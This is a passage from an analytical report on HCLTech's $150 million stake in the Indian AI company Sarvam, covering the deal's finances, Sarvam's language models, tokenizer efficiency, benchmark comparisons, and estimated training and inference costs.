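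A memorandum of understanding usually records what the parties intend to do without committing them to it. BTW Media's *HCLTech plans AI data centre in Odisha* reports that the companies have not disclosed the centre's capacity or a construction timetable, but figures from HCLTech's July call with analysts allow a rough estimate of the capacity. HCLTech had just announced an initial investment of Rs 3,500 crore in data centres, with the potential to reach 50 megawatts. Sudheer Guntupalli of Kotak Mahindra Asset Management calculated that 50 megawatts would cost nearly Rs 30,000 crore, and Vijayakumar agreed that this was about right. At that price, Rs 14,257 crore would pay for roughly 24 megawatts.

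HCLTech does not intend to pay for all of this itself. Vijayakumar said chip companies, equipment makers, lenders and clients who commit to using the capacity could help fund it, and that HCLTech would expand only as the first part earned cash. Another analyst, Gaurav Rateria of Morgan Stanley, asked why an IT services company needed its own data centres when it had sold cloud services for years without building a cloud. Vijayakumar replied that clients would keep more of their AI private this time, because their data was sensitive and small models were cheap to run. He also expected HCLTech to use some of the capacity in its contracts with clients abroad.

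Apart from the data centre, the companies do not appear to have announced a joint product or a named client by early December 2026. Six months is a short time in this business, where a bank can take longer just to choose a supplier. Still, HCLTech has not yet shown that the investment has produced any revenue.

### Why buy shares at all

HCLTech must have invested the $150 million for something other than access to Sarvam's models, because a supply contract would have given it that access, and it could have downloaded the published models for free.

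Sharma and Goel emphasise HCLTech's place in the industry. For decades, Indian IT companies made money by installing and adapting software that American companies owned. If AI models become the foundation of business software, the companies closest to those models may earn more than those that install them. Kunal Khanna, founder of the networking platform Match It Up, told them the deal lets HCLTech secure intellectual property at the deepest level of the technology.

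Khanna's claim goes too far. Sarvam's models belong to Sarvam, and a 10 percent shareholder has no right to use the company's property as its own. HCLTech may have obtained a licence or other rights in a private agreement, but it could have bought those without buying shares. The wider argument about moving closer to the models is better, though a 10 percent stake brings HCLTech only a little closer. If HCLTech's sales work made Sarvam worth $100 million more, its stake would gain about $10 million.

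A more convincing reason is to help Sarvam survive. A bank signing a multi-year contract would hesitate to build its claims system on models from a young company that might run out of money. HCLTech's cash makes that less likely. HCLTech could instead have paid in advance for several years of service, as an ordinary customer might, but it would then have had no share in any later rise in Sarvam's value.

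The investment may also give HCLTech better access to the team working on Sarvam's models, which is small and has little time to spare. If HCLTech needs that team to help train a model for a German manufacturer, being Sarvam's largest outside investor should help it get a response. Rishabh Sagar, who runs an AI video-editing company, made a similar point to Sharma and Goel when he listed access to talent and influence over products among the benefits. This influence is informal, however, and the partnership with IBM suggests it has limits.

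HCLTech has modest formal powers, based on what is publicly known. It cannot choose Sarvam's directors alone, decide which models the company builds or stop it from working with competitors. Indian company law lets shareholders with at least a tenth of the voting capital call a general meeting. HCLTech's 10.46 percent was enough in June, but the 9.95 percent it held after August may fall just short, depending on whether the investors' preference shares carry votes. At a meeting, it would still need other shareholders to support its proposals.

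### What $150 million means for HCLTech

HCLTech could lose the whole investment without serious harm. It made a net profit of $1.88 billion in the year to March 2026, so $150 million was about 8 percent of that. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for equipment and buildings, was $2.09 billion, or more than $150 million every four weeks. It also had $3.53 billion in cash at the end of March.

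HCLTech usually returns nearly all its profit to shareholders, so the investment was large relative to the cash it keeps. It paid out 97.6 percent of its profit as dividends, which left about $260 million of the year's free cash flow. The Sarvam shares cost more than half of that, though HCLTech could easily pay for them from its savings.

HCLTech's return could come from its Sarvam shares or from extra business. If the shares became worthless, HCLTech would need about $870 million in additional revenue to recover its $150 million, assuming the new work earned the company's usual operating margin of 17.2 percent. Spread over five years, that is about $175 million a year, or 1.2 percent of HCLTech's revenue. This is conceivable, but it is far more than a few pilot projects would bring in, and only business that HCLTech would not have won without Sarvam counts toward it.

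### The other AI partners

HCLTech's partnerships with American AI companies are more developed than its work with Sarvam. It has teams dedicated to OpenAI's products, and on the April call Vijayakumar cited recent work with two large retailers in Europe and the United States. In the June quarter it created a business unit for Google's Gemini Enterprise. It has also announced a partnership with Anthropic, the target of the US order in June. Under that partnership, HCLTech will set up another dedicated unit and build Claude models into some of its own software.

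These partnerships are consistent with the investment in Sarvam. An IT services company benefits from installing whatever its clients ask for, and Vijayakumar's design for company systems includes both small private models and powerful outside ones. But the partnerships also show the investment's limits. HCLTech's business abroad still depends heavily on American models, and the investment protects it from losing access to them only where Sarvam's models are good enough to replace them.

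A deal in November raises the question of whether HCLTech needed to buy shares in Sarvam. Deccan Chronicle's *HCLTech and Cohere Partner to Build and Deliver Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that HCLTech will work with Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, on industry-specific solutions using specially adapted models. Canada and Germany seem to be among the intended markets. The deal offers something very close to two of the benefits HCLTech expected from Sarvam, apparently without HCLTech buying shares in Cohere. Sarvam may still be the better partner in India, where its languages and nationality matter most, but HCLTech now has another source of sovereign AI for wealthy countries outside the United States.

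### How investors and analysts reacted

HCLTech announced the investment at 5.30 pm on 15 June, so investors could respond only the next day. The shares rose 3.42 percent in early trading, according to the Free Press Journal, while the Sensex, India's main share index, was up 0.29 percent. They ended the day at Rs 1,159.35, up 3.59 percent, according to the investment adviser MoneyWorks4Me.

HCLTech has about 2.7 billion shares, so the rise in its share price added more than $1 billion to the company's value, or about 7.6 times what it was paying for its stake. Investors can hardly have thought the Sarvam stake alone justified that increase. Some may have expected new business from the partnership or welcomed a sign that HCLTech had a plan for AI. Share prices also move by a few percent for many reasons, so a single day's rise is weak evidence that the deal was good.

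The Japanese bank Nomura kept its recommendation to buy HCLTech shares, with a target price of Rs 1,600, according to Business Today's *HCL Tech share price* (2026). That was 43 percent above the share price before the announcement. Nomura saw opportunities in business AI, multilingual models and government projects, according to NewsX's *HCLTech shares rally after Sarvam AI deal*. Morgan Stanley was more cautious, warning of the risk of poor execution and noting that HCLTech was buying a minority stake in an early-stage company, according to Whalesbook's *HCLTech Bets $150M on AI Startup Sarvam*, a second-hand account on an investment site.

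A week after the deal, the brokerage HDFC Institutional Equities lowered its recommendation on HCLTech from "buy" to "add" and cut its target price from Rs 1,465 to Rs 1,160. Business Today's *IT stock HCL Tech share price target sees cut* (2026) reports that the brokerage's reasons concerned HCLTech's main business: the company was no longer growing faster than its competitors, two clients were cutting their spending, and it was walking away from contracts. The new target was almost exactly the price the shares had reached after the Sarvam announcement. An analyst who liked the investment could still agree with the downgrade, since revenue from Sarvam was unlikely to arrive soon enough to affect the year's results.

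By 13 October the shares had risen to Rs 1,321, about 14 percent above their close on the day after the deal. Business Standard's *HCLTech's next test* (2026) linked that day's jump to good quarterly results, including new contracts and progress in AI. HCLTech had also raised the lower end of its growth forecast for the year from 1 to 2.5 percent.

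## The models Sarvam had built before the round

By the June 2026 round, Sarvam had two main language models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B. Both processed Indian scripts efficiently, and the larger one did well for its size on several tests of mathematics and web research. Neither was close to the world's best models. Sarvam also had specialised models for speech and scanned documents.

Its previous large model, Sarvam-M, had been poorly received. Sarvam built the 24-billion-parameter model by adapting Mistral Small, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and released it on 23 May 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam's Indic AI model*. It had only 334 downloads in two days, a post on the forum StartupTalky reports. Deedy Das of the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures called this "embarrassing" and questioned the value of such incremental work. Vivek Raghavan called the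 model an "important stepping stone".

### How Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B work

Sarvam unveiled the two new models in February 2026 and published their weights in March. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis dates the smaller model's release to 6 March in *Sarvam 30B (High) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Both models have an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use for free.

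Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small share of their parameters for each token, whereas an ordinary model uses all of them. In Sarvam's models, nearly every layer contains 128 small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. The layer runs only the highest-scoring experts and combines their results. According to Nvidia, which worked on the models with Sarvam, the router picks six experts per layer in the 30B model and eight in the 105B. One further expert in each of these layers processes every token.

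As a result, Sarvam 105B uses 10.3 billion parameters for each token, according to Sarvam AI's model card *sarvam-105b-fp8*. This is about a tenth of its 106 billion total. Sarvam 30B uses 2.4 billion of its 32 billion. Each token therefore takes about as much computation as in a much smaller ordinary model, but the machine still has to hold all the parameters in memory, since the router could choose any expert next. The 30B file in AIKosh, the Indian government's repository of models and datasets, is about 60 gigabytes. That is too large for most laptops, so Sarvam's laptop version stores each parameter in four bits instead of sixteen, which should reduce the file to about a quarter of that size.

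The 30B model suits telephone agents because its low number of active parameters helps it respond quickly, and callers notice even short delays. Nvidia and Sarvam aimed for the model to produce the first token of a reply within a second and each later token within 15 milliseconds, for 95 percent of requests. Nvidia reports that better software roughly doubled the number of tokens an H100 could produce within such limits, and that moving to its newer Blackwell chips doubled it again.

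### Training data and methods

Sarvam trained the 30B model on 16 trillion tokens and the 105B model on 12 trillion, according to its *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. Training the larger model still took about three times as much computation, because it uses over four times as many parameters per token. The data included code, web pages, mathematics, specialist texts and material in many languages. AI models generated some of the data.

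Sarvam hasn't disclosed what share of the 105B's training data was in Indian languages. It says only that "a substantial portion" of the training budget went to the ten most-spoken Indian languages, and that it balanced the data to favour reasoning, factual knowledge and software. For *Sarvam 1*, an earlier small model, it assembled 2 trillion tokens in ten Indian languages. If Sarvam used all of those tokens once to train the 105B, they would make up about 17 percent of the data, but it hasn't said whether it did.

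After this stage, Sarvam trained the models on example requests with good answers. It took many of the requests from public datasets, generated others where those were too easy or too similar, and produced the answers itself. The examples included long records of a model using software tools, and harmful requests paired with safe replies, some about risks specific to India.

The last stage was reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same problem several times, and software scores each attempt by checking the answer, running the code or applying a list of criteria. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the group's average. This comparison is uninformative if all the attempts succeed or all fail, so Sarvam removed problems that were always too easy or too hard and gave more attempts to those the model solved some of the time.

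### Why Indian scripts cost more tokens

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens before a model reads it. Most current tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, while a character in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, takes three. The developer runs a procedure over a large body of text, repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new token until the vocabulary is full. In mostly English text, whole English words soon become single tokens. Rarer scripts may get few merges or none, so a single character can take three tokens.

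Odia, the main language of Odisha, is a severe case. In *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, Shravan (2026) reports that Sarvam-M's tokenizer split a 37-character Odia sentence into 99 tokens, while Shravan's own tokenizer, designed for Indian scripts, needed 21. Sarvam-M used the same tokenizer as an existing Mistral model, and its vocabulary of 131,000 tokens had none for Odia characters.

For its new models, Sarvam made its own tokenizer, with a vocabulary twice as large. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compared it with other tokenizers on 2,009 sentences professionally translated into 25 combinations of Indian language and script. The table shows how many tokens each tokenizer needs per token of the same text in English.

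| Tokenizer | Hindi | Tamil | Odia | Median of all 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.78 | 7.63 | 12.48 | 4.98 |
| Sarvam-M | 1.79 | 2.18 | 12.93 | 2.26 |
| GPT-4o | 1.57 | 1.98 | 5.01 | 1.82 |
| Sarvam 30B and 105B | 1.31 | 1.47 | 1.43 | 1.53 |

Arimbur and colleagues use these ratios to calculate the monthly bill for a customer service bot that handles 100,000 conversations a month, each with 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens in English. At Sarvam's November 2026 prices of Rs 15 per million input tokens and Rs 60 per million output tokens, the bot would cost Rs 3,600 in English and about Rs 5,100 in Odia, where the same conversations need 1.43 times as many tokens. On OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which has the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, it would cost about Rs 9,400 in English and Rs 47,300 in Odia.

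Sarvam is about nine times cheaper in Odia. A factor of 3.5 comes from the tokenizer and the rest from Sarvam's lower price per token. In Hindi, India's biggest language, Sarvam is about three times cheaper, but the tokenizer accounts for a factor of only 1.2. The tokenizer therefore helps most in neglected scripts. It helps little with Hindi typed in Latin letters, which is how many Indians write it in messages. For such text, GPT-4o needs 1.28 tokens for each English token and Sarvam needs 1.20. Arimbur and colleagues did not test whether Sarvam's answers are good enough for the lower price to matter.

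### Sarvam's own test results

In its June announcement, Sarvam AI said Sarvam 105B "matches or outperforms larger reasoning models" on tests of knowledge, reasoning and agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. The technical post compares it with the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. DeepSeek's model has more than six times as many parameters as Sarvam's. The other three companies haven't published their models' sizes, so Sarvam could only assume those models were larger.

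All the scores below come from Sarvam's post of March 2026, and higher is better.

| Test | Sarvam 105B | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 25 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 87.5 | 72.0 | 92.7 | 70.5 |
| HMMT, February 2025 (harder mathematics) | 85.8 | 79.4 | 64.2 | 83.3 | 75.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78.7 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
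| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 71.7 | 73.3 | 61.9 | 80.2 | 55.9 |
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 81.7 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 81.9 | 83.7 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 49.5 | 3.2 | 20.0 | 28.3 | 14.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 48.9 | 68.1 | 66.6 |
| Tau2 (customer service with tools) | 68.3 | 62.0 | 49.7 | 65.9 | 64.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.2 | 8.5 | 12.1 | 14.3 | 9.6 |

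Sarvam's claim is about half right on these figures. Its model came first on three tests (mathematics, web research and customer service) and last on two (general knowledge and fixing software). It beat Claude 4 Sonnet on seven of the nine tests but o4-mini on only three. All four competitors came out in the first half of 2025 and had successors by the time Sarvam published the table. Sarvam says it is more useful to compare models trained with similar resources, since the newest ones take far more computing power. This is a fair way to judge the team's skill, but a customer who needed a model in 2026 could choose a newer one.

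Models can also do well on old tests because the questions were in their training data. Sarvam partly addressed this by testing its models on a programming contest from February 2026, held after their training data ended in June 2025. Sarvam 105B solved six of the eight problems on the first attempt, and Sarvam 30B solved four. The contest was in one of the easier divisions of Codeforces, a programming competition website, but the results suggest that the models can solve problems they have not seen before.

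At least one published score for the smaller model appears to be wrong. The technical post lists Sarvam 30B at 80.0 on AIME 25 without tools, but the company's documentation page, *Sarvam 30B*, lists it at 88.3, the same score as the larger model.

### Tests by others

Independent results published before the round were less flattering. On 2 April 2026, in *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B*, Artificial Analysis gave Sarvam 105B 18 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Open-weight models of similar size did better:

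| Model | Intelligence Index, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 27 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu, China) | 23 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 22 |
| Sarvam 105B | 18 |
| Sarvam 30B | 12 |
| Sarvam-M | 8 |

The result for GLM-4.5-Air is surprising because Sarvam's post shows Sarvam 105B ahead of it on 13 of 14 tests. The choice of tests probably explains the discrepancy. Sarvam left out a test in which models complete difficult jobs by typing commands into a computer. Sarvam 105B succeeded 1.5 percent of the time on that test, compared with 20.5 percent for GLM-4.5-Air. Sarvam 105B did lead in some agentic work, where Artificial Analysis gave it 25 points to GLM-4.5-Air's 21, which is consistent with the good results Sarvam reported in web research and customer service.

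Artificial Analysis found that both of Sarvam's models also answered far too many questions instead of declining the ones they were likely to get wrong. On a test of factual knowledge that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and does not penalise a model for declining to answer, the 105B scored -60 and the 30B -72. The banks and government offices Sarvam sells to can reduce the problem by giving the model the relevant documents with each question, but they cannot safely rely on its answers without them.

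By the second half of 2026, the leading models were far ahead of Sarvam's. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compiled developers' published scores in August. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.1 and Sarvam 105B scored 78.7, so Sarvam's model got more than three times as many questions wrong. On BrowseComp, one of Sarvam's best tests, its model scored 49.5, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 91.2. The widest gap was on Humanity's Last Exam, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7 and Sarvam 105B scored 11.2. That comparison may be unfair, because Claude had tools such as web search and Sarvam didn't report in its post that its own model did.

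A buyer can learn little about Sarvam's position from its highest scores. The company reports 98.6 on Math500 and 90.6 on MMLU, but Agarwal and Jain note that so many models now score near the top of these tests that the leading developers have stopped reporting them. They also found no published results from any Indian model on the newer tests of long software projects. The gap has probably grown since August, because the leading companies have released stronger models. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* page had no score for Sarvam 105B on the current version of the index.

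### Indian languages

Sarvam's strongest claim is about performance in Indian languages, but most of the evidence comes from a test it designed. The company translated 110 English prompts into 22 Indian languages, written in both their own scripts and Latin letters. Google's Gemini 3 then compared pairs of answers for fluency, language, usefulness and length, using English reference answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to help judge usefulness. Sarvam 105B won an average of 90 percent of its comparisons with other models, and 84 percent in science, mathematics and coding.

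This is good evidence that the model writes fluently in the right language and script, which many general models fail to do in the smaller languages. Because the prompts were translated from English, it is weaker evidence that the model understands what Indians ask. The judge was another company's model, which at least avoids the most obvious bias.

*IndicDBBench* (2026) uses a narrower and more objective test. A model has to turn a question into a database query, and software checks whether the query returns the right data. On a sample of 500 tasks, the paper found that Sarvam 105B's accuracy averaged 7.0 percentage points lower in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu than in English. The drop was 18.6 points for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B, but only 6.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. Training aimed at Indian languages had therefore not removed the disadvantage of asking in them, at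 least for this kind of work.

### Speech and documents

Many of Sarvam's customers use its speech models, which include Saaras v3 for transcribing speech and Bulbul v3 for producing it. The usual measure for transcription is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026), which introduces a competing system, reports a rate of 14.5 percent in Hindi for both Saaras v3 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Saaras did better in Assamese, with 19.1 percent to Gemini's 23.2, and in Kannada, with 31.2 percent to Gemini's 32.9, but slightly worse in Bengali and Gujarati. In Konkani it had 57.3 percent to Gemini's 80.9, but that test used only 11 minutes of audio.

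The same comparison includes IndicConformer, a free model from AI4Bharat, the project Pratyush Kumar co-founded. It made fewer errors than Saaras in all six languages, with an error rate of 13.8 percent in Hindi. Sarvam's advantage in speech is therefore unlikely to be accuracy alone. A customer that wants a telephone service also needs speed, a voice for the replies and someone to maintain the system.

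Sarvam Vision reads scanned pages, including handwriting and old records in Indian scripts. In February, the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India relayed claims in *India's Sarvam AI Surges Ahead of Global AI Leaders* that Sarvam's new models outperformed Gemini and ChatGPT on tests relevant to India. There is less independent evidence for Sarvam Vision than for the speech models. Agarwal and Jain found no Indian model with published results on the general image tests they reviewed, although those tests cover more than reading text.

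### What "trained from scratch in India" means

Sarvam describes its recent foundation models as "all trained from scratch in India". In technical usage, "from scratch" usually means that training started from random parameters. Sarvam 30B and 105B fit that description, and Sarvam trained them on chips in an Indian data centre. Sarvam built some of its other models on existing ones. Sarvam-M started from Mistral's finished model, and Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* explains that Sarvam built its translation model, Sarvam-Translate, on Google's Gemma 3.

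Critics disputed the originality of Sarvam 105B within hours of its launch. They examined its configuration file, which lists the model's dimensions and components, and called it a "scaled-down DeepSeek architecture clone", according to *Is Sarvam A DeepSeek Clone* (Rao, 2026). The design does borrow a memory-saving method from the Chinese company's DeepSeek-V3 model, which stores a compressed record of earlier tokens in a conversation. Pratyush Kumar replied that his team admired DeepSeek and learned from its research. A Sarvam engineer added that all the company's models were "foundational and trained from scratch".

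Sarvam has the stronger argument. The file describes only the design, while the model's abilities come from its trained parameters. Rao compares using the design to building a house from someone else's floor plan. DeepSeek had published its design for others to use, and its mixture-of-experts approach goes back to a 1991 paper. Sarvam could not simply have loaded DeepSeek's parameters, because Sarvam's tokenizer has about twice as many entries and its model is less than a sixth of the size.

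Sarvam's claim that it developed and carried out every stage of training in-house is less well supported. Nvidia says its engineers "helped Sarvam AI build" the models, and that Sarvam trained them with Nvidia's software. This is ordinary practice, and Sarvam can keep using the published software without asking Nvidia each time. Sarvam also has not named the models that generated its synthetic training data. If some were foreign, Sarvam 105B may have learned partly from their output, even though none of its parameters came from them.

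Agarwal and Jain place both models in their highest category, "fully indigenous". Their definition requires training from scratch, computing power in India or under Indian control, and a significant share of data from Indian sources. The first two conditions are well supported. For the third, they cite only Sarvam's internal curation of its datasets, which does not show where the data came from. Agarwal and Jain work at the Aadhaar authority, where Raghavan held a senior role, so they are not complete outsiders.

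## What the money is meant to buy

Sarvam plans to spend the money on a larger model, on chips to train it and serve customers, and on staff. It has not published how much will go to each. The final training run for a trillion-parameter model would cost roughly $24 million, or 8 percent of the $309 million raised. Most of the money will therefore probably go to other things, and the chips for serving customers could easily cost more than that run.

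### The stated uses

In its June announcement, Sarvam AI said the investment would fund research on its "next frontier model", meant for agentic work, coding and cybersecurity. It would also pay for "access to compute at scale", so that Sarvam could do more work inside its customers' organisations. The next day, Vivek Raghavan said the money would go towards training larger models, expanding inference infrastructure, building agentic AI and hiring (Agarwal, 2026, *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional*). Kanchwala reports much the same plans for the August money.

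To train a model for coding and agentic work, Sarvam has to collect or build thousands of long practice tasks, such as software projects with known faults, and run programs that check whether each attempt worked. Cybersecurity training also needs practice networks to attack and defend. Sarvam would have to decide who may use the resulting model, because attackers could also use it to find security flaws. Its models need to improve a lot at coding, given the 105B's weak results on fixing real software.

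Sarvam AI says its "forward deployed engineers" work alongside a customer's own teams until an agent is ready for everyday use. At an insurer, one might connect a voice agent to the policy records, limit what it can promise callers and study the calls that went wrong. This work is expensive because every new customer needs more of it. HCLTech's engineers do similar work and could take on some of it.

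Sarvam had just over 200 employees in June. Raghavan wanted to add "world-class talent" from abroad but gave no target number. At the end of July the company announced an office in San Francisco and the hiring of Devendra Singh Chaplot, a researcher who had worked at Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab and, most recently, xAI. It is unclear how much of his time Chaplot gives to Sarvam. Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam Unveils New AI Models, Hires Former xAI Researcher Devendra Chaplot* (2026) describes his appointment as strengthening the research team, while Kanchwala, in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*, describes an advisory role.

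### The trillion-parameter model

Pratyush Kumar announced the larger model on 30 July at Epoch 2026, Sarvam's first developer conference. It would have more than a trillion parameters, about ten times as many as Sarvam 105B, and Sarvam was training it from scratch in India. Kumar wanted it to be competitive in coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research, and expected it within six months, or by the end of January 2027.

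On 17 November, Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported that Sarvam still planned to launch the model "soon". Its intended uses now included work on biological molecules and industrial 3D printing. Sarvam does not appear to have released the model by early December. It was still within its own schedule, but had not said how much of the training was complete, how many parameters the model would use for each token or how much data it would be trained on.

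The new model also has no promised price. The headline of Kanchwala's July article says it will be five times cheaper than global rivals, but the article itself gives roughly that ratio for Sarvam 105B.

Sarvam released an upgraded version of the 105B on 22 November, with better reasoning and use of software tools. In *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, Kanchwala relays a comparison on eight tests of conversational agents, in which it averaged 73.9. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was just ahead with 74.0, while GPT-6 Luna, from OpenAI, scored only 66.3. These are small, cheap models, and Sarvam itself puts the upgrade in the "Flash-Lite" class, so it is not the frontier model that Sarvam said the round would fund. It is still a useful product, and a compressed version fits on a single 96-gigabyte graphics card, so a customer could run it without a large server.

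### What the final training run might cost

A common estimate of the number of operations needed to train a model is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more.

Sarvam 105B uses 10.3 billion parameters for each token and learned from 12 trillion tokens:

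6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7.4 × 10²³ operations

An H100 can perform just under 1,000 trillion operations a second at the precision common in training. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data or for other chips, so this estimate uses an average of 300 trillion. At that rate, one GPU-hour provides about 1.08 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the training run takes about 690,000 GPU-hours. The 4,096 chips that the IndiaAI Mission assigned to Sarvam could finish it in a week.

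For the larger model, assume exactly a trillion parameters, a tenth of them active as in the 105B, and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × 100 billion × 30 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is 24 times as much computation, or about 16.7 million GPU-hours, which would occupy the same 4,096 chips for nearly six months.

The ministry's 2025 price list puts an hour on an H100 at Rs 400.50 on the market, Rs 139 at the lowest bid, and about Rs 83 after the 40 percent subsidy. Kanchwala reports that in November Pratyush Kumar also put the discount at 40 percent and said the subsidy went to the cloud companies, not to Sarvam. This is evidence that the state did not pay Sarvam's whole computing bill.

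| | Sarvam 105B | Assumed trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 690,000 | 16.7 million |
| Cost at the market price ($4.21 an hour) | $2.9 million | $70 million |
| Cost at the lowest bid ($1.46) | $1.0 million | $24 million |
| Cost after the subsidy ($0.88) | $0.6 million | $15 million |
| Lowest-bid cost as a share of $309 million | 0.3% | 8% |

The number of active parameters is the most doubtful assumption. Developers often activate a smaller share of a bigger model, and with 40 billion active the lowest-bid cost would fall to about $10 million. If the chips averaged only 150 trillion operations a second, every cost in the table would double. Sarvam has not said whether it is getting subsidised chips for the new model, or which chips it is using. Newer chips do more work per hour but also cost more per hour. Even at the market price, the final run would cost less than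 a quarter of the money raised.

### What the calculation leaves out

Sarvam's first allotment of chips suggests how much computing can go to work other than final training runs. On the assumptions above, the final runs for its 30B and 105B models took about 900,000 GPU-hours, or 5 percent of the roughly 18 million the allotment could provide.

Part of the difference may be idle time, or chips that Sarvam received late or gave back early. Much of it was probably work that produced no finished model. Sarvam chose its mixture of training data after "multiple ablations", trial runs that change or remove one ingredient to measure its effect. Training runs also fail. A faulty chip can stop thousands of others, and if the model starts getting worse, engineers must return to a saved copy and repeat the work. Nvidia says that training models above 100 billion parameters takes thousands of highly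 reliable GPUs, and that keeping the parameters synchronised across them became a networking problem for Sarvam.

Reinforcement learning adds to the cost of computing, because a single attempt at a coding task can use tens of thousands of tokens. Sarvam has not published how much computing it used for reinforcement learning or for generating synthetic training data.

The larger model almost certainly won't need as many as 20 GPU-hours in total for each GPU-hour of its final run, because Sarvam can run most experiments on small models and reuse the software and much of the data it already has. At 20 to 1, its computing would cost about $480 million at the lowest bid, more than the whole round. If computing outside the final run cost three times as much as the run itself, the total would be about $100 million, a third of the round.

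Salaries are extra. At an average of $75,000 a year, which is only a guess, 200 employees would cost the company $15 million a year. The foreign researchers Raghavan wants would each cost far more.

### How a token factory works

At the July conference, Sarvam also introduced a service that runs AI models on machines in India. It opened the service to developers and companies on 17 November as Token Factory. Token Factory runs Sarvam's models and several open-weight models from other developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) reports that many people objected to Sarvam offering Chinese models because it campaigns for Indian independence in AI. Kumar replied that many Indian companies need fast responses and data that stays in the country, which global providers do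 not always offer.

According to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026), the service has three main layers of software: an engine that runs the models on GPUs, a cache that stores reusable work, and a control plane that sends requests to suitable machines and adjusts capacity to demand. The software runs on chips supported by networking, power and cooling.

Suppose an insurer sends a 20-page policy and asks whether it covers flood damage. The control plane assigns the request to a machine. The engine first processes the whole policy and the question, a stage called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. If the next customer asks about the same policy, the engine can reuse the cached results for the policy and process only the new question.

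*Multi-Engine LLM Inferencing Platform*, a technical description from the Indian online retailer Meesho, explains that prefill involves heavy calculation that a chip can do in parallel, while memory speed often limits decode. To write each token, the chip has to fetch the model's active parameters from memory, which takes longer than the calculations. Sarvam has built software that runs the two stages on separate groups of chips, so that a long document does not delay another user's answer.

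A chip can compensate for slow memory by generating answers for many customers at once, using each parameter it fetches for several answers. This lowers the cost per token, but only when enough customers are waiting, and a larger group makes each customer's answer slower. Telephone agents, which have to reply quickly, therefore cost more to run than a program that summarises documents overnight. Better software helps in both cases. Sarvam reports that its 30B model produces three to six times as many tokens per H100 as a Qwen3 model at the same speed for each user.

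A server with eight H100s, each rented at Rs 139 an hour, costs about Rs 1,100 an hour whether or not anyone uses it. At the end of 2026 Sarvam was charging Rs 10 per million input tokens and Rs 25 per million output tokens for its 105B model. If customers send three input tokens for every output token, and none of the input is cached, each million output tokens brings in Rs 55. The server then has to generate about 20 million output tokens an hour, or 5,600 a second, to cover its rent. If customers use it only half the time, it has to generate tokens twice as fast during that time.

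### Why serving can take more capital than training

Inference takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. By that measure, serving Sarvam 105B would take more computation than its final training run after about 36 trillion tokens. In June Sarvam said its platform handled 10 million requests a day from developers' software. If each request used 1,200 tokens on the 105B, reaching 36 trillion would take about eight years. But Sarvam also said usage had tripled in three months, and if it kept growing at that rate, it would take about ten months. Growth rarely stays that fast, and many of these requests probably go to the smaller speech models, but serving a successful model could soon take more computation than training it did.

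Counting operations also understates the cost of inference, because generating tokens leaves much of a chip's computing power idle. An inference service needs enough chips every day to handle its busiest hour, whereas a company can stop renting chips for training when the run ends. Renting 2,000 H100s for three years at Rs 139 an hour each would cost about $77 million, roughly three times the cost of the final training run for the assumed trillion-parameter model. Customers' payments would cover some or all of that, but Sarvam might have to commit to renting the chips before it has the customers.

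### Token prices

At the conference, Sarvam announced that its 105B model would cost $0.80 per million "blended" tokens, an average of the input and output prices. It compared this with $4.50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and $9 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The price has since fallen a long way. These are some of the rates in Sarvam AI's *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits*, in rupees per million tokens:

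| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 10 | 0.25 | 25 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash (Z.AI) | 13.5 | 2.5 | 45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14 | 0.25 | 55 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 35 | 10 | 90 |
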